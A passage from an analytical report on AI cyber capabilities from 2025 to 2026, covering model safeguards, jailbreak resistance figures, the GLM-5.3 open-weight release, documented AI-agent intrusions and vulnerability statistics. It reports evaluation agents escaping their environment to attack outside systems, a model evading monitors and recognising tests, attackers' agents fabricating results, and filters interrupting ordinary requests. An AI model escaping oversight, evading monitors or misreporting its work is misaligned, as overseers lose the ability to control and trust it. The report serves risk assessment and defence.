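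OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. At launch, ordinary users could have GPT-6 Astra review code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the full cyber abilities first, and approved defenders were to get them later. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model for vetted users, trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

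The case for these limits is that they give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model. A company that hosts its model can also watch how people use it and close accounts. The 2025 critique made a similar point in OpenAI's favour, that small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does, and that the company can then withdraw the model.

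#### Who pays for the safeguards

The first complaint concerns ordinary work unrelated to hacking. Fable's filter passes requests it flags as possibly dangerous to an older model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites an Anthropic table in which Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The blogger attributes the gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks with no cyber content.

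In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz estimates that the filter interrupts roughly 5% of a user's requests. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that stops 5% of requests would stop about 500 of every 10,000, and at most one of those would be malicious. Mowshowitz still defends the filter, because Anthropic was never going to give everyone the unrestricted model. A user who dislikes the interruptions can go back to the older model, but would then be using it for every request.

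That defence works less well for security staff. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit showed that a flaw was dangerous, though someone reading the code might have dismissed it as harmless. A small company that makes booking software for clinics could use default Astra to find suspicious code, but it would need approval to have the model write the exploit that would settle how urgent the problem was. Smaller firms may struggle to get that approval. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards create more friction for defenders than it ultimately wants.

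#### How well the limits hold

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests in this set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making 20 attempts would get past the refusals at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 0.83$$

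Refusals by the model are only one safeguard, though. Separate filters check the conversation, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. The company also has a chance to notice each of the 20 attempts. Progress against jailbreaks has been uneven. OpenAI found that resistance to them had fallen during development of the GPT-6.2 models. It adjusted what the models would refuse, but according to Mowshowitz this repaired only part of the loss.

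A Critical model could also cause damage without a malicious user. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI then built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the simulated runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to try. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes the absence of attacks in tests like these less reassuring.

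### GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, presented GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay that way, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

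The delay was short, and by early September anyone could download the weights. Z.ai can screen and monitor requests on its own servers, but not requests to copies running elsewhere. It also can't withdraw the model, so the 2025 argument that a company can react to early misuse does not apply.

Z.ai emphasised the benefits for defence. *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company's models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, averaging 26.6 years old, with the oldest dating from 1981. The count rates E1 on the evidence scale because it comes from Z.ai itself. It also covers the whole GLM family, so it doesn't isolate GLM-5.3's contribution.

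Two outside assessments of GLM-5.3 followed in September. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the first on September 17 and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, on September 29 and concluded that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own.

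In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from GLM-5.3 being about six percentage points worse to three points better. If they were repeated tries at a smaller number of flaws, as in many such tests, the uncertainty is larger. The two models were therefore close on this test, but this doesn't show that they are equally capable at other tasks. Mythos Preview also dated from April, and by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models.

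Fasano and colleagues also tested the models' safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, and never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its approach was safer. The team's results on ability are easier to trust because they are consistent with CAISI's finding and Epoch AI's attacks on the full Firefox browser.

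Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. The booking-software company that can't get approval for Mythos can run GLM-5.3 and ask it for an exploit. The open release removed much of the unfairness users had complained about, but it also gave attackers the same help.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag depends on the level of ability $s$ that someone chooses to measure:

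$$L(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

Each $t$ is the date when the first model of that kind reached the level. With the level set at Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's 410 attempts, the lag was about 4.3 months between the two announcements, or slightly longer if measured to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Lee and Barry of Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Part of the difference may come from when the lag is measured. When they published their estimate on October 16, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for this work and Mythos Preview was 6.3 months old. If GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, open-weight models took about four months to catch up, and by mid-October they were matching a closed model more than six months old. The age of the matched model grows each day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model, then drops.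 An average over time will therefore be higher than the lag on the day of a release.

Lbath and colleagues conclude more loosely that open-weight models followed "within months" in finding flaws and proving them. They used published results on real software to record when systems first worked without human help. This method could make the lag look shorter, because an open-weight model can reach that level of autonomy while still being much less skilled than a closed one. It could also make the lag look longer for a model that few people have tried, because a result is dated only once somebody has used the model on real software and reported it.

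The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI measure ability with sets of prepared tasks, which allow a more controlled comparison because every model faces the same work. But once the best closed models solve nearly every task in a set, an open-weight model can match them on it and still be far behind on harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol could complete nearly all of The Last Ones but failed every run on Zero Energy, a harder network. A lag measured only on The Last Ones would have missed that difference.

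All these estimates may use the wrong starting date for attackers, most of whom never had access to Mythos Preview. The public versions of later models also restrict exploit writing. Someone without approval might therefore have found GLM-5.3 more useful for writing exploits than any available closed model, even though it was months behind the best model.

### What four months bought

The head start was about 131 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to that of GLM-5.3. For a flaw to be gone by then, defenders had to find it, fix it and install the fix:

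$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} < 131 \text{ days}$$

A browser that updates itself, like Firefox, can easily meet that deadline. If an agent found a flaw in the clinics' booking program on the first day, and the developers took the full 90 days that researchers commonly allow, the clinics would have 41 days to install the update. In large companies, updates can take more than six months to reach most machines, and many of those machines would miss the deadline even if the developers fixed the flaw overnight.

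Maintainers fixed vulnerabilities more slowly than they were found. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing's partners found in critical software. Nearly five months into the project, around the time GLM-5.3's weights were released, maintainers had fixed only 7% to 15% of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger, depending on which of the company's counts is right. At the faster rate, fixing the rest would take about two more years.

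Those figures understate the benefit because they leave out most of what partners fixed in their own software. They also don't show how many of the unfixed flaws GLM-5.3 could find, and nobody has published a comparison of the two models' findings. If GLM-5.3 finds the same flaws, attackers now have a decent chance of reaching them before they are fixed. The backlog is less dangerous than it looks if the model mostly finds different ones.

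The delay thus helped organisations that had early access, could write their own fixes and could install them quickly. It did much less for volunteer maintainers and for the clinics that depend on someone else's updates. A longer head start would help them only if people kept fixing flaws and installing updates throughout it, and several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. After the Zero Energy results in December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, Constantin reports.

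The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the danger from open-weight models has been overstated. On October 6, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model, which weakened the case for banning such releases. But a month is a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to explain it. Attacks are also unusually hard to trace to GLM-5.3, because a criminal who runs it on private hardware leaves no account or log with an AI company. The best-documented cases of attackers using AI agents come from companies that could see the misuse on their own servers.

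## November 2025 to November 2026: use by attackers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. It spent ten days mapping the operation and closing the accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

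### Agents that stopped for approval

People began each attack by naming a target. Several Claude agents then mapped the target's systems, searched them for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits, mostly with ordinary open-source security tools. The agents wrote up their findings, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, the agents collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved access to particularly sensitive systems and made the final decision about what to take.

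In one example from the report, the agents worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the person worked for two to ten minutes. Even if every hour of the agents' work needed ten minutes of review, one person could have supervised about six attacks at once. Waiting for approval therefore probably did little to limit how many organisations the group could attack.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People still made the few decisions that determined whether an attack continued. In an earlier case, from June 2025, people directed the operation throughout.

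The flaw in Anthropic's example was a server-side request forgery, a long-known type of flaw. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone already knew of this flaw or the others. The attackers made little use of advanced exploits, so most of the flaws were probably N-days or ordinary mistakes in the victims' own systems.

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. An agent can test a password by trying to log in, but judging whether a document is secret requires knowing what is already public. The attackers had to check every result Claude claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

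Anthropic had the agents' requests on its servers, which is good evidence of what Claude did. At peak, the agents performed several operations per second, far too many for a person to have typed. But the company could not see work the attackers did by hand or with other models, so the agents' true share of the campaign may have been lower than 80%. Anthropic also named no victims and published no technical traces for outsiders to check, so the case rates E1 on the evidence scale.

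### The two-factor bypass

On May 11, 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known cybercriminals had partnered to use it against many organisations at once. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, a second check after the password, such as a code sent to a phone. It targeted a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser.

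To use the script, the attacker still needed a valid username and password. If a clinic used the tool to run its server, a criminal who had stolen the administrator's password could have logged in without the phone code.

The flaw was a logic error, which a fuzzer could not have detected. A developer had written an exception to the second check based on a mistaken assumption about what could be trusted. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks language models are good at spotting such errors because they can compare what the developer intended with what the code allows.

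Google had the script but no record of how the criminals made it. The script had textbook formatting, detailed help menus, many explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently invented. From these signs, Google concluded with high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It did not think the model was its own Gemini.

The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person who had found the flaw could have asked a model for the script and received the same comments and help menus. The style also does not show whether an agent worked alone or a person guided a chatbot line by line.

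John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, thinks there are probably many more AI-made zero-days than anyone has traced, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). He may well be right, since an attacker can remove most of this kind of evidence by deleting the comments. That also means nobody can estimate how many there are.

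The exploit may never have harmed anyone. SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' errors in implementing it probably interfered with its use, and Google warned the tool's developers, who released a fix. Google named neither the criminals nor the tool. SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* says it is unclear when the criminals made the exploit, so outsiders can't tell how advanced a model it required.

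### Agents with other people's exploits

Most of the other attackers whose methods became public in 2026 used N-days or weak passwords. Google's May report describes a North Korean group, APT45, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proofs of concept.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered an unusually detailed record of one such agent. A Chinese-speaking attacker who used the names knaithe and KnYuan ran the model DeepSeek in an agent framework. From a session on May 7, 2026, Unit 42 could recover only one instruction from the attacker, the initial task. The agent picked a known flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, and downloaded a public proof of concept. It then listed 84 Langflow servers and found one running a vulnerable version.

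The attack failed because the server lacked the settings needed to exploit the flaw. The agent then dismissed Langflow as a low-value target. The attacker's wider campaign used seven vulnerabilities, and its confirmed damage came from manual exploitation. The agent chose its own targets, which the autonomy scale reserves for A5, but it did not break into any of them in this session.

*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a similar division of labour in a campaign across six countries in Asia. The AI organised the work, while the exploitation still depended on conventional scripts. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents from this period, including one in Taiwan in which an attacker took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. In these incidents, attackers usually got in through weaknesses in how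 organisations handled logins, such as weak passwords or badly configured sign-on systems. An agent can try many of these without finding a new software flaw.

In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI exploited a previously unknown flaw and attacked several outside systems without human direction, as Lbath and colleagues record.

In late August, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that after the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, another campaign hit hundreds of organisations. The monitoring company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build the exploits. Within minutes of breaking into one network, they had an administrator account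 for all of it.

The PaperCut campaign did far more damage than the two-factor bypass, although its operators used flaws that were already public. The claim that AI wrote the exploits rests on GreyNoise's judgement, and they would have worked just as well if people had written them. The models probably helped mainly by saving time, which mattered because the fix was only days old and many organisations had not yet installed it.

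Google's September report described a criminal who used a group of agents to build and launch a large-scale operation to steal login details in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. But Google said at the time that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

### ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI

Companies often pay penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. By 2026, anyone could download open-source frameworks that used AI agents to do much of this work, and attackers began to run them against organisations without permission.

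ARTEX attracted the most attention. On October 30, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described highly automated intrusions by attackers using such frameworks and advised organisations how to protect themselves. Two weeks later the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports the warning and lists four other frameworks in use, including CAIRN, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI.

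These frameworks can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics as the target responds. The intrusions otherwise relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and machines without the latest updates. Google wrote its ARTEX report with Mandiant, its unit that investigates break-ins for victims. This makes the evidence stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because investigators can see what happened inside the victim's network.

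The best account of CyberStrikeAI in use comes from the security company TrendAI, which examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. The servers held tools, target lists, logs and command histories. One operator had used CyberStrikeAI to divide an attack among 44 agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The agents' jobs included exploring a target, finding and exploiting flaws, controlling hacked machines, stealing data and writing reports. The system could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

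Over a short period in October, the agents tested for flaws at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. They produced a report on each in the same format, which persuaded TrendAI that the reports came from a fixed software process rather than a person taking notes. TrendAI counted the organisations tested, and the reports of weaknesses don't prove that the attacker got into any of them.

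In the second of TrendAI's three cases, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan and to write tools. The attacker stole land records, passwords and email from a mapping server that still had its default password. In the third, an experienced attacker used AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns against network equipment and servers between January and October. The most automated of the three operations was not clearly the most harmful. TrendAI concluded that attackers now had more labour, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors."

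Exposed servers provide unusually detailed evidence because they hold the attacker's own files. But this evidence is biased, because an attacker who leaves a server open to the internet is probably more careless than most. A more skilled group could be using better agents without leaving anything for TrendAI or Google to find.

### exploit_agent

On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", reported that attackers had crossed the line that Google had not seen anyone cross in September. The evidence was another exposed server, which held a multi-agent system called exploit_agent.

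The system repeatedly compared the code of popular web applications before and after announcements of security patches. It inferred the flaw from the changes, drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. It could use several language models, including leading models and others that ran on local machines.

Anthropic and Epoch AI had shown in laboratory tests that models could turn patches into exploits. exploit_agent's server contained the same method, along with data stolen from victims. It also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder keep control of a hacked website. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers.

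#### Targets and attribution

Data about the victims suggests that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state. It attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the system's files (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

One Russian comment was an instruction to enter the keys for the language models "right here, not in the chat", which sounds a lot like a coding assistant's note to the person it is helping. If so, someone was talking to the assistant in Russian. That supports Google's reading, but it doesn't establish where that person lived or whom they worked for. The operator could also have copied the file from somebody else. Another comment described the keys as being for a "pilot" of exploit_agent, which suggests that the operator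 was still trying the system out.

#### What ran without a person

The accounts differ on how much of the attack was automatic. Otto writes that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion, but the Google statement he quotes covers only finding flaws and exploiting them. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, likewise said the attacker had used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations".

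Vanderlee's statement matters because the files on the server do not by themselves show that exploit_agent carried out the break-ins. The software shows what the agent was built to do, and the stolen data shows that somebody broke into something, but the same operator also had conventional scripts for guessing passwords and could have used those instead. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more cautiously to Information Age, as "set up" to go from a published fix to an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step.

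The public accounts give even less detail about what happened after a break-in. They mention scripts for exploring networks and keeping access, but not whether exploit_agent or a person ran them. People at least set up the system and supplied the keys, and the concentration on French websites suggests that someone also chose the targets. Exploit_agent therefore looks more like A4 than A5 on the autonomy scale.

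Even A4 counts only if most of the results hold up. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Neither Matthews nor Otto gives a success rate, names the flaws the system exploited or mentions a log of a complete unattended attack. Google is in a better position than a model's developer to judge the system impartially, although it sells security services and is building automated defences. Its claim is credible, but outsiders can't yet check the most important part.

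#### Noise and failed exploits

Google notes that frameworks like these "trade stealth for velocity". They leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code, which makes them easier to detect. Irregular's tests had shown a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra. Some AI-written exploits also don't work.

Neither problem protects a small organisation very much. Suppose the booking program is one of 20 web applications that release a security fix in the same month, and the system has only a 5% chance of turning each fix into a working exploit. If the chances are independent, it will get at least one working exploit with probability

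$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

That exploit will usually work on every site that runs the same unpatched version. If 3,000 clinics use the booking program and a fifth of them have not updated it, the exploit exposes 600 clinics. The 19 failures use some computing time and may trigger a few alerts, but many small clinics have nobody watching for alerts. Failed attempts are a much bigger drawback against a bank or a government agency, whose security staff may notice the first one and block the rest.

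#### Whether reading a patch is discovery

Google describes exploit_agent as automating "vulnerability discovery", but its work would not count as discovery under the definitions in a survey by Lbath and colleagues. An agent discovers a flaw, by their definition, when it reports a real one without being pointed to a candidate. It validates a flaw when it starts with a candidate from any source and shows that the flaw is real, for instance by writing an exploit. A patch announcement points to a candidate, so exploit_agent's work was mostly validation.

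Google's wording is partly justified. An announcement may reveal little more than that a program had a security problem, so the agent still has to work out what it was. Even Mythos Preview could not trigger every flaw in Anthropic's study of Firefox patches. The distinction is also less clear when maintainers disguise a fix as a routine change, because an agent that recognises the fix has had very little help.

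The distinction still matters for anyone who runs the software, because installing updates promptly protects against exploit_agent but not against an agent that finds zero-days. exploit_agent also depended on maintainers to keep publishing fixes.

Attackers may still prefer known flaws to zero-days. Riley reports Google's view that analysing a patched flaw may be more efficient than searching for a zero-day because there is a finite amount of material to examine. Hultquist told Matthews that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale."

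### The cases compared

Nobody has publicly documented an attacker's agent that both found a zero-day and used it to break into a system without human help. In the two-factor case, the flaw was new, but the model's role is uncertain and the exploit may never have worked in practice. The evidence of an agent running unattended is strongest for exploit_agent, but it used flaws that maintainers had already fixed.

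In the table, "AI" means agents or models did the step, and "by design" means the software included agents for the step but the public account doesn't confirm that they succeeded. ARTEX has no row because the reports on it combine many separate intrusions.

| Case | Choosing the target | Finding the flaw | Confirming it | Writing the exploit | Delivering it | Acting inside | New flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
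| GTG-1002, September 2025 | People | AI | AI | AI | AI, after approval | AI, with some approvals | Not stated |
| Two-factor bypass, reported May 2026 | People | AI helped, Google infers | Unclear | AI helped, Google infers | Possibly never | None reported | Yes |
| knaithe's agent, May 7, 2026 | AI | Already public | AI | Downloaded | AI, failed | Not reached | No |
| Second PaperCut campaign, August 2026 | AI helped | Already public | AI helped | Probably AI | AI helped | Unclear | No longer |
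| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | Unclear | AI | AI | AI, by design | AI, by design | AI, by design | Not stated |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Probably people | AI, from patches | Unclear | AI | AI | Unclear | No |

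## What vulnerability and attack records show up to November 2026

The documented attacks show what some criminals and spies did with AI agents, but not how common such attacks are. Public records of vulnerabilities and attacks cover far more software. If agents had made flaws much easier to find or attacks much quicker to launch, these records should show more flaws, faster attacks or both. Up to November 2026, they showed more than twice as many flaws and no clear sign of faster attacks.

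### Twice as many flaws

Lbath and colleagues compared 2026 with earlier years using the public CVE list of October 31, which held 304,028 records published since 2018. From January to October 2026, organisations published 89,749 records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

The list also grows when organisations write up more of the flaws they find. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft accounted for two thirds of the increase. Garrity (2026) notes in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that VulnCheck had expanded its issuing of records. But changes in record-keeping probably don't explain most of the growth, because the number of records rose in every class of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest issuers.

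Only 2,290 of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in all of 2025. The difference accounts for about 4% of the increase in records, but AI's true share is probably much higher, since fewer than half of the 2026 records name any finder. Who published the new records is better evidence of AI's role. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software, after years in which that number had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3. Third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, issued 1.6 times as many. Vendors had always had access to their own code, but in 2026 they became much better at searching it, probably because of AI agents.

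The new flaws were also somewhat more serious. The share rated critical or high, meaning a severity score of at least 7 out of 10, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The share was already rising before the surge. For a fixed set of issuers, it went from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, before jumping to 57%. Records that credit an AI system were about as severe as other records from the same issuers, so the flaws AI systems find don't seem unusually dangerous.

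Severe flaws at least ten years old surfaced 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of the others, so this figure describes a small part of all software. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warn against treating a flaw's age as a measure of its importance. An old flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach. Its age also doesn't show that it was unknown, since brokers and government contractors have searched the same programs for decades without publishing what they found. If some of them had been keeping these old flaws secret, fixing the flaws also deprives someone of a way to attack.

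### An unchanged time to fix

The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, gives each vendor 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but the data for that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixes.

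The steady median doesn't prove that vendors were coping. Many probably work to the deadline, which would keep the median near 120 days whatever their workload. The median also excludes flaws that vendors haven't fixed. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports one year and 200 the next, and each year fixes 50 flaws in 100 days each. The median stays at 100 days, but the backlog of unfixed flaws grows from 50 to 200. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the sample is little help in judging how vendors handle reports from AI systems.

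Chrome's bug tracker provides more direct evidence of how quickly flaws are fixed. Google fixed outside reports in a median of 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system, it took 16 to 26 days. A well-staffed team can evidently handle such reports quickly.

### Why the attack figures seem to disagree

Lbath and colleagues measured the speed of attacks with a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists flaws once it has reliable evidence of their exploitation. They found that attacks had not sped up. Public exploit code also appeared no sooner, with a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

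Other figures look more alarming. Mandiant puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which Czarniak's *Demystifying AI Exploits* (2026) interprets to mean that attackers often strike a week before a patch exists. Garrity found that the median time from CVE record to attack fell by a third, although earlier figures in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) make another of VulnCheck's measures look flat. According to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026), Google counted more exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days come from *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

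| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | Median days from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Median days from CVE record to first evidence of attack | 120 in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Share attacked by the day of the record | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025, 23.4% in early 2026 |
| Mandiant | Mean days from patch to first known attack | 63 in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |
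| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | 127 in 2025, 141 from January to August 2026 |
| Google | Exploited zero-days | 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024, 90 in 2025 |

Mandiant's figure is a mean, so a few zero-days exploited long before their patches can make it negative. Suppose attackers first exploit seven flaws 5 days after the patch and three others 35 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 5 days after the patch. Mandiant's average and the CISA median could therefore both be accurate for the same attacks. Mandiant's average had fallen to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused most of that decline.

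The two medians differ because they are calculated from different sets of flaws. The CISA series leaves out every flaw that took more than 90 days to reach the catalogue, while VulnCheck's includes flaws that attackers first used years after disclosure. VulnCheck's median may have fallen from 120 to 80 days partly because the surge in new records gave attackers many more flaws only a few months old to choose from. The quickest attacks don't seem to explain the drop, since attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of their CVE records in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

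Google counts exploited flaws, while the other sources mostly measure speed. It counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or 17.6 a month, about two thirds more than the 10.6 a month in 2025. VulnCheck reported a much smaller rise, of 10%, to 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, but its count includes old flaws and ends two months earlier. Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". It counted 90 zero-days in 2025, about 7.5 a month, which was within the usual range of 60 to 100 a year.

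The sources' findings therefore conflict less than their headlines do. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 but a smaller share of those disclosed, and the fastest attacks came no sooner than before. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026.

### Three finders and a flood of failed attacks

None of these measures counts victims, so a flaw that let attackers into three servers and one that let them into a million would each count once. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by WordPress and many other websites, showed in October 2026 how much these measures can leave out.

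Lbath and colleagues record that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, but don't say whether any of them used a language model. RAND's older estimates put the chance that even one other finder would disclose a given flaw within six weeks at less than 2%. One famous case can't establish a new rate, because flaws with only one finder get little attention. But such collisions should become more common if many people search the same code with similar models. Filippo Valsorda, an open-source developer, describes many flaws as "shallow" to language models. He suggests that a maintainer can now ban someone who sends a bad report and wait for a better report of the same flaw.

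Attacks on the two flaws that soon became known as PHP2Shell began on October 17, four days before the patches, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Attempts multiplied after the patches came out. By October 22, Cloudflare had counted millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Banks in Japan went offline anyway, presumably as a precaution.

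In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026), experts said that most of the exploits in circulation worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack, then withdrew the claim. Some exploitation attempts came from botnets (networks of hijacked devices) trying to take over more machines.

*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a week later attackers had taken full control of some Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had still not broken into any WordPress site. More than 22 million systems were potentially at risk. Counting attempts would therefore have greatly overstated the damage, and none of it would have appeared in a count of break-ins confirmed in the first week.

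### Two readings of a flat line

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why attacks hadn't sped up. Defenders may have kept up with a larger number of more serious flaws. Or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't capture. There isn't yet enough evidence in the records to tell which explanation is right.

The first explanation is fairly weak outside large vendors. A fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. If most of these flaws stayed open somewhere, attackers could have used them sooner had they wanted to.

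The timing supports the second explanation. The study's attack figures cover CVE records published up to mid-July 2026, because later flaws had not had enough time to appear in the catalogue. At that point Anthropic still restricted its best exploit-writing models, and Z.ai had not yet released GLM-5.3. The August PaperCut attacks and Google's discovery of exploit_agent came later. The flat line therefore mostly covers a period when few attackers had access to the models that wrote exploits within hours in tests.

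The catalogue also misses many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoys, which are real vulnerable machines left open to attack. CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws. An attack on a decoy doesn't prove that a real organisation was harmed, but a large increase in small attacks could easily go unrecorded.

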